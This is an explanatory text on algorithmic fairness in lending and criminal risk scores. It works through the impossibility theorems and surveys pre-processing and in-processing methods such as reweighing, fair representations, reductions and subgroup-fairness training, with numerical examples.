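Chouldechova's argument rests on an identity that holds for every classifier. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. The classifier produces *N* × *p* × TPR true positives and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

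(1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which one can rearrange as

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

In the lending example, the right-hand side is 620/380 × 220/580 × 580/620 = 57.9% for group A, and 440/560 × 160/340 × 340/440 = 28.6% for group B. Both match the false positive rates in the original table.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For the lender's two groups, the false positive rate would be 2.08 times as high in group A. For COMPAS, it would be 1.63 times as high among Black defendants as among White ones. The actual ratio was 1.91, so the difference in base rates could account for much, but not all, of the gap ProPublica found.

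Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the outcome get the same average score in each group.

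The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if the available features allow perfect prediction. To see why, let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* that of people who would default. If the two balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, so

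*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, or *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

With base rates of 62% and 44%, this gives *x* = 1.63 × (1 − *y*) for group A and *x* = 0.79 × (1 − *y*) for group B. Both equations can hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The lender's scores are calibrated but not balanced. People who would repay have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.58 in group B, and people who would default have an average score of 0.48 in group A and 0.33 in group B.

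Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Hedden's two rooms had equal base rates and calibrated scores, yet very different error rates. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can always satisfy the conditions, but that score would not help tell people apart. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a judge who estimates probabilities would not avoid it.

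### Responses to the conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Larger compromises are possible, and Chouldechova worked out some of them for COMPAS. If a flag had to have the same predictive value for Black defendants as for White defendants (59.1%), lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level would raise their false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who are not flagged, from 28% to about 70%.

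When she let the predictive values differ by a few points, a much wider range of error rates became possible. By the identity, if Black defendants had the same two error rates as White defendants, 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants. Some people may accept this 11-point gap to get equal error rates. But the identity shows only that these figures are consistent with one another, and a court would still need a predictor accurate enough to achieve them.

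Another response is to choose the criterion according to what the decision does to people. Suppose judges give the minimum sentence to everyone below the cutoff and the maximum to everyone above it. Chouldechova showed that, among defendants who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the difference in their false positive rates times the gap between the two sentences. If the minimum is no jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend are nearly twice as likely to go to jail as White ones. A score above the cutoff might instead lead to help with housing or drug treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extra false positives among Black inmates seem unfair if they lead to prison, but not if they lead to useful services.

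This approach often leaves only one error rate to equalize, and the theorems do not rule out equalizing it along with predictive values. Doing so may still be a bad idea, because the lender could equalize its true positive rates and positive predictive values by making worse decisions in group A, refusing about 101 more people who would repay and approving about five more who would default. Chouldechova is also wary of equalizing only one error rate, because this may increase the gap in the other. She thinks that in some cases it may be better to equalize both error rates and give up equal predictive values.

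Some philosophers and computer scientists reject one of the criteria. Hedden, for example, keeps calibration but denies that fairness requires equal error rates. Heidari and colleagues favor neither criterion in general but think a decision-maker seldom needs both. A decision-maker who requires equalized odds assumes that people with the same true outcome are equally deserving, while one who requires equal predictive values assumes this of people with the same prediction. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting.

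This removes the conflict only for people who have settled the moral question, and in bail decisions many have not. A defendant who would not reoffend can object to facing a higher risk of jail than similar defendants of another race. A judge can also reasonably want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict. They consider calibration clearly crucial for a risk score, but think it may still be important to know that the score is unbalanced.

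Green and Hu argue that a conflict between statistics does not show that fairness is impossible, and that to think so is "mistaking the map for the territory". This is a fair criticism of how people often cite the theorems, though less so of the theorems themselves. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude only that almost any set of risk scores will be open to a natural complaint of bias.

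The theorems also take the base rates and the consequences of a decision as given, but governments can change both. A court could jail fewer people on the basis of a score, so that false positives do less harm. Higher wages in group B could raise its repayment rate toward 62%, and the conflict would shrink as the base rates converged. Neither change would help the lender decide on the applications it has now.

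## Correcting the training data

A lender that has chosen a fairness criterion still needs a classifier that meets it. It can start by correcting the training data, an approach called pre-processing. One argument for pre-processing is that unfairness often enters through the data. At St George's, for example, a program that predicted the panel's decisions more accurately would only have copied its bias more closely.

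The other, practical argument is that the organization that holds the data often isn't the one that builds the classifier. A credit bureau could correct its files once and sell them to many lenders, who would each train their own model, whether or not they cared about fairness. Corrected data can also help a company that uses old software with a training procedure nobody can change. Most of the methods below aim at statistical parity.

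### Reweighing

The simplest method leaves every record unchanged but gives some more weight than others during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011) call this reweighing in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Suppose the lender knows whether each of the 2,000 people in the lending example repaid.

1. Find the share of people in each group, the share with each label, and the share with each combination of the two.
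2. Give every record the weight P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label). The top of the fraction is the share the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share.
3. Train the classifier as usual, but multiply each record's error by its weight.

| Group and label | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
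| A, repaid | 620 | 26.5% | 31% | 0.855 | 530 |
| A, defaulted | 380 | 23.5% | 19% | 1.237 | 470 |
| B, repaid | 440 | 26.5% | 22% | 1.205 | 530 |
| B, defaulted | 560 | 23.5% | 28% | 0.839 | 470 |

In the weighted data, 53% of each group repays, so the label is independent of the group. The classifier's decisions may still depend on the group, because the features depend on it. Suppose the lender uses only income, and three income bands had original scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier trained on the weighted data gives them scores of 0.77, 0.60 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves the same people as before, 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

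Reweighing narrows the gap between groups much more when the features are only proxies for group membership. In the earlier example with two districts and two banks, neither feature predicted repayment within a group. Training on the weighted records gives everyone there a score of 0.53, the same result as Pope and Sydnor's averaging, and the gap of 80 points disappears. Income, however, predicts repayment within each group, and the weights preserve that relationship. Kamiran and Calders therefore claim only that a classifier trained on balanced data is "likely" to discriminate less.

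### Resampling and relabeling

For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, duplicating some records and dropping others so that each combination of group and label appears as often as its weight implies. They can choose these records at random or start with borderline cases, where they think discrimination is most likely to have affected the outcome.

Their more intrusive method, which they call massaging, changes the labels themselves. It relabels some people in the disadvantaged group as positive and an equal number in the other group as negative, so the total number of positive labels stays the same. With *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* people in the groups and *n* in total, the number of pairs to change is

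*M* = (gap in base rates) × *n<sub>A</sub>* × *n<sub>B</sub>* / *n*.

For the lender this is 0.18 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 90. A preliminary model ranks everyone by their chance of a positive label. The method then picks the defaulters in group B with the highest scores and the repayers in group A with the lowest. These labels already fit the model's predictions badly, so changing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. In group B, the method relabels 40 defaulters with a score of 0.8 and 50 with a score of 0.6 as repayers. In group A, it relabels 40 repayers with a score of 0.2 and 50 with a score of 0.6 as defaulters.

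If the lender uses only income, the new labels again change no decisions. If it also uses group membership, the score of group A's middle band falls to 0.43, and the lender refuses everyone in it. This equalizes the two groups' selection rates at 50% by leveling down. Kamiran and Calders don't want a classifier to use the protected trait when it makes decisions, but a good proxy for it could have a similar effect.

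Closing one gap can also widen another. Kamiran and Calders illustrate relabeling with ten job applicants, of whom the employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women. The procedure removes this gap by swapping the labels of two applicants chosen by the ranking, a native woman whom the employer rejected and a non-native man whom it hired. Before the swap, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives were labeled as hired; afterwards, all the natives and none of the non-natives were. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, but a procedure that considers only sex does nothing to prevent it.

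### Moving the features to a common distribution

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) changes the features and keeps the labels, because a classifier can treat two groups very differently only if its data reveal, at least roughly, who belongs to which group. In the lending example, someone could guess that everyone the lender approves is in group A and everyone it refuses is in group B. This guess is wrong for 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two, is 35%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

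The same guess works against any classifier that breaks the four-fifths rule. If it selects a share *q* of the disadvantaged group, it must select at least *q* / 0.8 = 1.25*q* of the other group. The balanced error rate of the guess is then at most

(*q* + 1 − 1.25*q*) / 2 = 1/2 − *q*/8.

An auditor can therefore test a dataset without seeing a classifier, by trying to predict the group from the features. If even the best possible prediction has a higher balanced error rate than this, no classifier that uses the data and selects at least a share *q* of the disadvantaged group can break the rule. The test is much less useful when a decision-maker selects few people. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of the other breaks the rule, but guessing people's group from its decisions has a balanced error rate of 49.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

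When a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues repair it by replacing each person's value with one that depends only on their rank within their own group:

repaired value = *F*<sub>\*</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*F<sub>g</sub>*(*x*)).

*F<sub>g</sub>*(*x*) is the rank of value *x* within group *g*, and *F*<sub>\*</sub><sup>−1</sup> gives the value at that rank in a common distribution. With two groups, the common value is midway between the groups' values at that rank. In an invented example, women's scores on a college admission test have an average of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both are given 625. A partial repair moves each value only some of the way. A repair that moves each value halfway would give the woman 687.5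 and the man 562.5.

The repair preserves each person's rank within their own group, so a decision-maker can still pick the strongest candidates from each group. Feldman and colleagues compare it with a Texas law that also ranks students against their own schoolmates, admitting the top tenth of every high school's class to the University of Texas.

If the lender repairs its scores in this way and breaks ties by lot, each group has 200 people at 0.8, 300 at 0.7, 300 at 0.4 and 200 at 0.2. The lender then approves 500 people in each group, but it achieves this parity only by refusing 300 people in group A whose original score was 0.6, while approving everyone in group B with the same original score. The repair gives both groups the same distribution of scores, and the threshold determines whether the lender levels up or down. With a threshold of 0.35, it would have approved 80% of each group.

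The method needs features that have an order, and it repairs each one separately. It would not help with the two districts and two banks, which reveal the group only in combination.

### Prototypes

To hide the group from combinations of features, one has to change the whole record at once. The new version is called a fair representation. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are typical records that the program invents. A person with features *x* belongs to prototype *k*, located at *v<sub>k</sub>*, with probability

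*M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = exp(−*d*(*x*, *v<sub>k</sub>*)) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(−*d*(*x*, *v<sub>j</sub>*)),

where *d* is a distance. The program chooses the prototypes so as to minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

- Parity: the difference between the groups' average membership in each prototype, added up over all prototypes.
- Reconstruction: how far a person's original features are from those one would infer from the prototypes.
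- Prediction: how badly the prototypes predict the label.

The parity term constrains decisions indirectly. If each prototype has its own score *w<sub>k</sub>*, a person's score is Σ *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) × *w<sub>k</sub>*. Two groups with the same average membership in every prototype therefore have the same average score, whatever the values of *w<sub>k</sub>*.

However, equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Everyone in group A belongs to the first with probability 0.6, so everyone scores 0.66. In group B, half the people belong to it with probability 1 and half with probability 0.2, so half score 0.9 and half score 0.42. Both groups average 0.66, but a threshold of 0.5 selects all of group A and only half of group B. Parity would hold if the lender saw only one prototype for each person, drawn at random according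 to these probabilities.

Zemel and colleagues took the idea from Dwork and colleagues' work on individual fairness, but their program learns part of the metric from the data. It estimates how much each feature should count toward the distance, and it can use different weights for each group. For example, high grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another. They also propose that an impartial party build the representation and that a vendor who sees only that representation build the classifier.

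The weights on the three terms need to be chosen carefully. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) reports that the method gave all 1,000 people in a German credit dataset a positive label, which achieves parity but makes the data useless.

### Training against an adversary

Later methods replace the prototypes with an encoder, a neural network that turns each record into a new list of numbers. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the person's group from those numbers. Edwards and Storkey used this method to aim for statistical parity. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, extended it to equalized odds and equal opportunity, and proved a fairness guarantee for classifiers later trained on the encoder's output.

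Training alternates between two steps. First, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder changes to make the label easier to predict and the group harder to guess. Then the encoder stays fixed while the adversary improves its guesses. For statistical parity, the adversary's score is

P(guess A | group A) + P(guess B | group B) − 1,

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an adversary that is always right. The guarantee is that no classifier using only the representation can have a larger gap in selection rates than the score of the best possible adversary.

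The proof uses the same guess as Feldman and colleagues' test. If a classifier selects a larger share of group A than of group B, an adversary can guess A for everyone the classifier approves and B for everyone it refuses. This adversary's score is the selection rate in group A plus the refusal rate in group B, minus 1, which equals the gap in selection rates. For the lender's original rule, this is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. The best adversary's score is therefore at least as large as the gap.

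If the best adversary scores 0.05, no lender using only the representation can produce a gap of more than five points, even deliberately. The bound also limits accuracy. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have a gap of 18 points, so perfect prediction is impossible from any representation with a bound below 0.18. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and its best score limits the sum of the gaps in the two error rates. This guarantee applies only to the label used in training, while the parity guarantee covers any later prediction task.

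In practice, engineers know only their own adversary's score, and a better adversary might have scored higher. In the example of the districts and banks, an adversary that considers one feature at a time scores 0, which wrongly suggests that the data are safe. One that gives points for each feature and applies a cutoff to the total can reach 0.4. One that considers the features in combination scores 0.8, which is also the gap in selection rates that the lender produced from these features.

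Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner with a weak adversary will underestimate how unfair later classifiers can be. They give their adversary the whole representation, because the classifier's predictions alone contain less information. Data owners can also train new and stronger adversaries on the finished representation. If one of these predicts group membership better than the original adversary did, the original score was too low. If none does, the group may still not be hidden, because a lender may later use a more powerful program than any the owner tried.

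### Tailoring the correction to the task

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that making the whole record independent of the protected trait removes too much information. They measure dependence by the highest correlation between any function of the record and any function of the trait. A prediction is a function of the record, so it can never depend on the trait more than the record does. Making the whole record independent may therefore discard information that would not have made the predictions unequal.

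Their method penalizes only the dependence of the predictions, and repeats the following steps:

1. A transformation edits the features, and if necessary the labels, within set limits on how far each may move.
2. A model learns to predict the edited labels from the edited features. It doesn't see the trait, and it has no penalty for unfairness.
3. Another network estimates how strongly the model's predictions still depend on the trait.
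4. The transformation changes so as to reduce both the model's errors and this dependence.

The model in the second step stands in for the classifier that a future user will train without considering fairness. Sohn and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the improvement carries over to classifiers the data owner has never seen, which they believe is a new result for methods tailored to a prediction task. The stand-in model must be flexible enough to include the user's type of classifier, both must predict the edited labels well, and the edits must be small. The user's classifier must also respond smoothly to small changes in a record, which decision trees may not do. In their tests, the method generally balanced accuracy and parity slightly better than other forms of pre-processing, including reweighing, though changing the training procedure itself did slightly better.

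Each new applicant's data must also go through the transformation, which requires knowing the applicant's protected trait. Feldman and colleagues' repair has the same drawback because it needs each person's rank within their group. Reweighing uses the trait only in training, so it is easier to combine with a ban on using the trait in decisions.

### The choice inside an edited record

Editing records to meet a moral target can hide that someone chose the target. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a course text, describes relabeling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias, which is a good description when the labels are wrong. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau whose records show that companies favored White men for senior positions. New labels could estimate whom fair employers would have hired. But they also apply their methods to a bank whose records are correct. Some of its customers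 have relatives who would help with the mortgage if they lost their jobs. The bank can't observe this support, which is more common in some ethnic groups, so ethnicity helps to predict default.

The same calculation corrects a record in the first case, but in the second it records people as repaying who did not, because someone has decided that the bank should disregard a real difference. There may be good reasons for that decision, such as Hellman's or Eidelson's, but a lender that receives only the edited file can't tell that anyone made it. The scores also no longer estimate the probability of repayment. If the lender in the worked example trains on the new labels and uses group membership, it will give group B's middle band a score of 0.77, although only 60% of those people repay.

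Sohn and colleagues count it as an advantage that users of their data can protect fairness "unwittingly". They also tested the method on photographs of faces, where a classifier labelled a higher share of women than men as smiling. The method edited the photographs so that women smiled less and men smiled more, and anyone who received only the edited photographs could not know which smiles were real.

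Defenders of pre-processing can reply that unedited records also preserve choices, such as whom the lender approved in the past and what it counted as a default. That is a good reason to correct the data, but it doesn't justify hiding the correction. Kamiran and Calders tested their classifiers on unaltered records, which at least shows how the predictions compare with what was originally recorded. Disclosure is easiest with reweighing, since the lender can publish four weights that anyone can check or remove. An encoder's output is much harder to inspect, and a user without access to the original records cannot see what the encoder changed.

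## Changing what the classifier is trained to do

In-processing changes the goal of training and leaves the records unchanged. It either adds a penalty for unfairness to the prediction error or minimizes the error while keeping unfairness within a limit. In both cases, a number sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A lender can publish that number, and a regulator can ask the lender to change it.

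Training can widen a gap that is already in the data. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Calders and Verwer on census records in which about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 points. A simple classifier trained on these records produced a gap of 34 points, and one trained without the column for sex still produced a gap of 28. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that most learning programs are designed to produce simple rules, and so discard rare patterns. High-earning women were rare in these records.

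According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), in-processing generally offers the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Many in-processing methods need the protected trait only during training, so the lender does not have to ask new applicants for it.

### A penalty on information about the trait

Kamishima and colleagues helped to popularize the term "fairness-aware". They avoided "discrimination" partly because data miners often use that word to mean classification. Their method modifies logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The program chooses the weights *Θ* that minimize

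−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln P(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>i</sub>*) + *η* × *R* + (*λ*/2) × ‖*Θ*‖².

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the labels *y* from the features *x* and the trait *s*. The last keeps the weights small, a common precaution against fitting accidents in the data. *R* is the "prejudice remover", and *η* sets how much it counts:

*R* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>i</sub>*) × ln [P(*y* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) / P(*y*)].

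P(*y* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) is the average probability the model gives to outcome *y* in person *i*'s group, and P(*y*) is the average for everyone. *R* estimates the mutual information between prediction and trait, which is how much one learns about either from knowing the other. The lender's original scores average 0.62 in group A, 0.44 in group B and 0.53 overall, so *R* is about 0.016 per applicant. It would be zero if the two groups had the same average.

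Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates, which is a weakness of both this penalty and Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. The model also has separate weights for each group, so the lender must know an applicant's group to score her.

### A limit on covariance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted a classifier that never uses the trait in a decision. They could not easily constrain selection rates directly. A selection rate changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary, the line between refusal and approval, so most small adjustments to the formula leave it unchanged and give the program no direction to follow. They constrained the covariance between the trait *z* and a person's signed distance *d<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) from the boundary, which is positive on the approval side. The program minimizes the prediction loss *L*(*θ*) subject to

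|(1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*) × *d<sub>θ</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)| ≤ *c*,

where *z̄* is the average of *z* and *c* is the limit. With two groups, the covariance is the gap in average distance multiplied by each group's share of the population. If the lender measures distance as the score minus 0.5, the gap is 0.18 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.045. For logistic regression and similar classifiers the problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

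Zafar and colleagues also turned the problem around. The lender states how much accuracy it is willing to lose, and the program makes the covariance as small as possible within that allowance:

minimize |covariance| subject to *L*(*θ*) ≤ (1 + *γ*) × *L*(*θ*\*),

where *θ*\* is the ordinary classifier. They had in mind the "business necessity" defense in American law, under which an employer can justify some unequal effect but should cause no more than its needs require. In a further version, the lender can protect chosen people whom the ordinary classifier would have approved from losing their approval.

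The covariance is only a stand-in for equal selection rates. Equal rates do not always bring it close to zero in a large sample, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do. If a lender approves everyone, the selection rates are equal, but the covariance can be far from zero because group A may be much farther above the boundary on average. Zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates either. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of in-processing generally, that penalties and substitute measures cannot guarantee that the constraint itself is met. It proposes a network layer whose output is defined as the solution to an optimization problem.

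### A game over the price of unfairness

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that constrains the rates themselves and can use almost any existing training program. The method covers statistical parity, equalized odds and other criteria that compare average decisions in fixed sets of people. It does not cover calibration or equal positive predictive values, because those compare sets of people that depend on the classifier's output.

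Let *v<sub>k</sub>*(*Q*) be the amount by which a classifier *Q* breaks constraint *k*, with a negative value if there is room to spare. The Lagrangian adds a price *λ<sub>k</sub>* for each violation to the error:

*L*(*Q*, *λ*) = error(*Q*) + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *λ<sub>k</sub>* × *v<sub>k</sub>*(*Q*).

A learner chooses *Q* to make this sum small, while an opponent chooses prices, with a total of at most *B*, to make it large. When neither can gain by changing, the learner has the most accurate classifier that meets the constraints, provided *B* is large enough. To get there, the two play many rounds:

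1. The opponent sets *λ<sub>k</sub>* = *B* × exp(*θ<sub>k</sub>*) / (1 + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*θ<sub>j</sub>*)). Every *θ<sub>k</sub>* starts at 0.
2. The learner trains a classifier on data that give each person one cost for approval and another for refusal, with the prices included.
3. The opponent adds *η* × *v<sub>k</sub>* to each *θ<sub>k</sub>*, which raises the price of the constraints that the learner broke.

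Suppose the lender's classifier can use group membership, and each group's selection rate may differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points. Each of the two groups has an upper and a lower limit, so there are four constraints. Let *B* = 2 and *η* = 1. In the first round all four multipliers are equal and their effects cancel, so the learner produces the original rule, which approves 80% of group A, 50% of group B and 65% overall. Group A exceeds its upper limit by 0.10, and group B falls short of its lower limit by 0.10. The other two constraints are met by a margin of 0.20. The opponent therefore sets *θ* to 0.10 for the two violated constraints and −0.20 for the other two, which makes their multipliers 0.456 and 0.338 respectively.

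With groups of equal size, these penalties add 2 × (0.456 − 0.338) = 0.236 to the loss from approving anyone in group A, and subtract the same amount in group B. A wrong decision has a loss of 1. For a member of group A with score *s*, the average loss is therefore (1 − *s*) + 0.236 if she is approved and *s* if she is refused, so approval has the lower loss only if *s* is above 0.618. In group B the cutoff is 0.382. In the second round the learner refuses group A's middle band, which has a score of 0.6, and both selection rates are 50%.

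That rule is stricter than the constraints require, so the weight on the constraints starts to fall. When the resulting penalty drops below 0.2, the learner approves the middle band again, the 30-point gap returns, and the weight rises. A single classifier must treat all 300 people in that band alike, so it either breaks the limit or is stricter than necessary. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a randomized mixture, in which the lender draws one of the classifiers from all the rounds for each applicant and follows its decision. The mixture approaches one third of the original rule and two thirds of the stricter one, which gives selection rates of 60% and 50%. It makes 1,440 correct decisions out of 2,000 on average, compared with 1,420 for the best single classifier within the limit.

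The extra accuracy comes from making some decisions at random. Each member of group A's middle band has a one-in-three chance of a loan, so two identical applicants can get different answers. For people who dislike this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of penalties for unfairness and keeping a single classifier that doesn't randomize. This works only with few groups. With four, the grid has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds, which they think would take too much computation to search.

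*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the game to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as whether a lender approves a loan, refuses it or offers a smaller one.

### Training for the worst-served group

A similar game produces a minimax classifier, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. In Diana and colleagues' algorithm, a regulator gives each group a weight *λ<sub>k</sub>*, which starts at the group's share of the data. The learner minimizes Σ *λ<sub>k</sub>* × *ε<sub>k</sub>*, where *ε<sub>k</sub>* is the average loss in group *k*. The regulator then multiplies each weight by exp(*η* × *ε<sub>k</sub>*), so groups with larger losses count for more in the next round. The groups may overlap, and the finished classifier need not use the trait. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) has a simpler procedure, in which each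 training step uses an example from the group that is currently worst off.

If the loss is the share of creditworthy people refused, the pure minimax solution is to approve everyone. Diana and colleagues avoid this with a second algorithm, which minimizes overall error while keeping every group's loss below a cap *γ*. The weights start at zero, and the update becomes

*λ<sub>k</sub>* ← max(*λ<sub>k</sub>* + *η* × (*ε<sub>k</sub>* − *γ*), 0).

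Suppose the cap is 15% and *η* is 1. Group A, at 6.5%, gets no extra weight, while group B, at 22.7%, gains 0.077 in the first round. If the lender can use group membership, it can meet the cap by approving 170 of the 500 people in group B who score 0.2. Of those 170, 34 would repay and 136 would default. So a regulator who sets the cap is deciding how many defaults to accept for each reliable borrower who gets a loan.

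Minimax training sometimes changes nothing. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, describes cases in which ordinary training already gives the minimax solution.

### Gerrymandering and combinations of traits

A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint for race and another for sex and still exclude everyone with a particular combination of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population in which race and sex are unrelated and each divides people into equal halves. A classifier that approves only the Black men and the White women approves half of each race and half of each sex, but rejects every Black woman and every White man.

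| Selection rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks one trait at a time will find perfect parity. Adding the four combinations to the list of constraints solves this case, but the number of combinations doubles with every further yes-or-no trait, and 18 traits give 262,144 of them. As with multicalibration, the constraint cannot cover every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only groups that a fairly simple rule can define, and give each gap a weight equal to the group's size. Statistical parity holds with tolerance *γ* if, for every such group *g*,

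P(*g*) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | *g*)| ≤ *γ*.

For Black women in the example, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The auditor can find a violation without checking every group by training a program to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected traits alone. In the example, always guessing "approved" is right half the time. The rule "refused if a Black woman, otherwise approved" is right 75% of the time, which reveals the group that the classifier excludes. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to a learning problem of this kind. No known method solves it quickly in every case, but ordinary learning programs often do well in practice.

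Training then becomes a game between the auditor and the learner. The auditor looks for the group with the worst violation, and the learner retrains with a penalty for that violation. In the practical version, each responds to the average of the other's past moves. On a dataset about communities and crime, this approximately equalized false positive rates across all groups that can be defined by scoring people on 18 protected attributes and applying a cutoff to the total. The classifiers were still accurate enough to be useful.

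Gerrymandering can be unintentional. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later tests in which common methods, including reweighting and training against an adversary, often produced classifiers that passed for each trait separately but failed for combinations of traits. Two recent methods can handle more groups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) uses a single adversary regardless of the number of subgroups, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses solvers for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

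Neither settles how finely to divide people into groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that a survey with six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations yields well over a thousand categories, and that so many constraints may rule out every good classifier, or every classifier. Kearns and colleagues' weighting by size partly solves this problem because very small groups hardly count, but it also gives those groups little protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a lender that approves 65% of all applicants could refuse every member of a minority that makes up 1% of applicants.

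### Constraints that fail on new people

Small groups cause a statistical problem too. The program enforces a constraint on the people in its training data, but the constraint may not hold as well for new applicants. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the likely discrepancy between the two is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples from the group, so a group with a hundredth as many examples has about ten times the discrepancy.

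Large neural networks can make the constraint ineffective. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes tests on photographs of faces using MinDiff, which penalizes differences between groups' predictions. The penalty reduced the gap in false negative rates from 48% to 37% in a small network but had almost no effect in large ones. The large networks eventually fitted the training data perfectly, which left no gap in training error rates for the penalty to reduce.

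The problem is worse when few records include the trait. An experiment in *FRAPPE* (2023) kept the trait for only 0.1% of the training records. The gap soon vanished among those people but kept growing among new people. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reduced this kind of failure by having the learner fit the model to one part of the data while its opponent enforced the constraints on another. Even so, *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) found that the field had no widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints.

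Combinations of traits make the problem acute, because a gap between two small subgroups may be pure chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents SAFER, which penalizes only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in general but 60% of some subgroup. If the subgroup has 20 members, the margin of error is about 21 points, so the gap of 10 points counts as zero. If it has 2,000 members, the margin is about 2 points and the excess is about 8. Apart from some smoothing and a small extra term that applies to every gap, SAFER minimizes

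prediction loss + *λ* × average over subgroups of max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error).

During each update, the program treats the standard error as fixed. Otherwise it could lower the penalty by making its estimates less certain, without narrowing any gap.

On a German credit dataset, where chance could explain almost every gap, SAFER predicted as well as an ordinary classifier. When the researchers removed the allowance for chance and made the penalty strong, the prediction loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a probability of 50%. The classifier lost nearly all its predictive power in removing gaps that may not have existed. Across five datasets, SAFER also had the lowest average loss among the methods that at least halved the excess gap. Agarwal and colleagues' method did so on two datasets and the prejudice remover on one, though the methods did not all use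 the same kind of underlying model.

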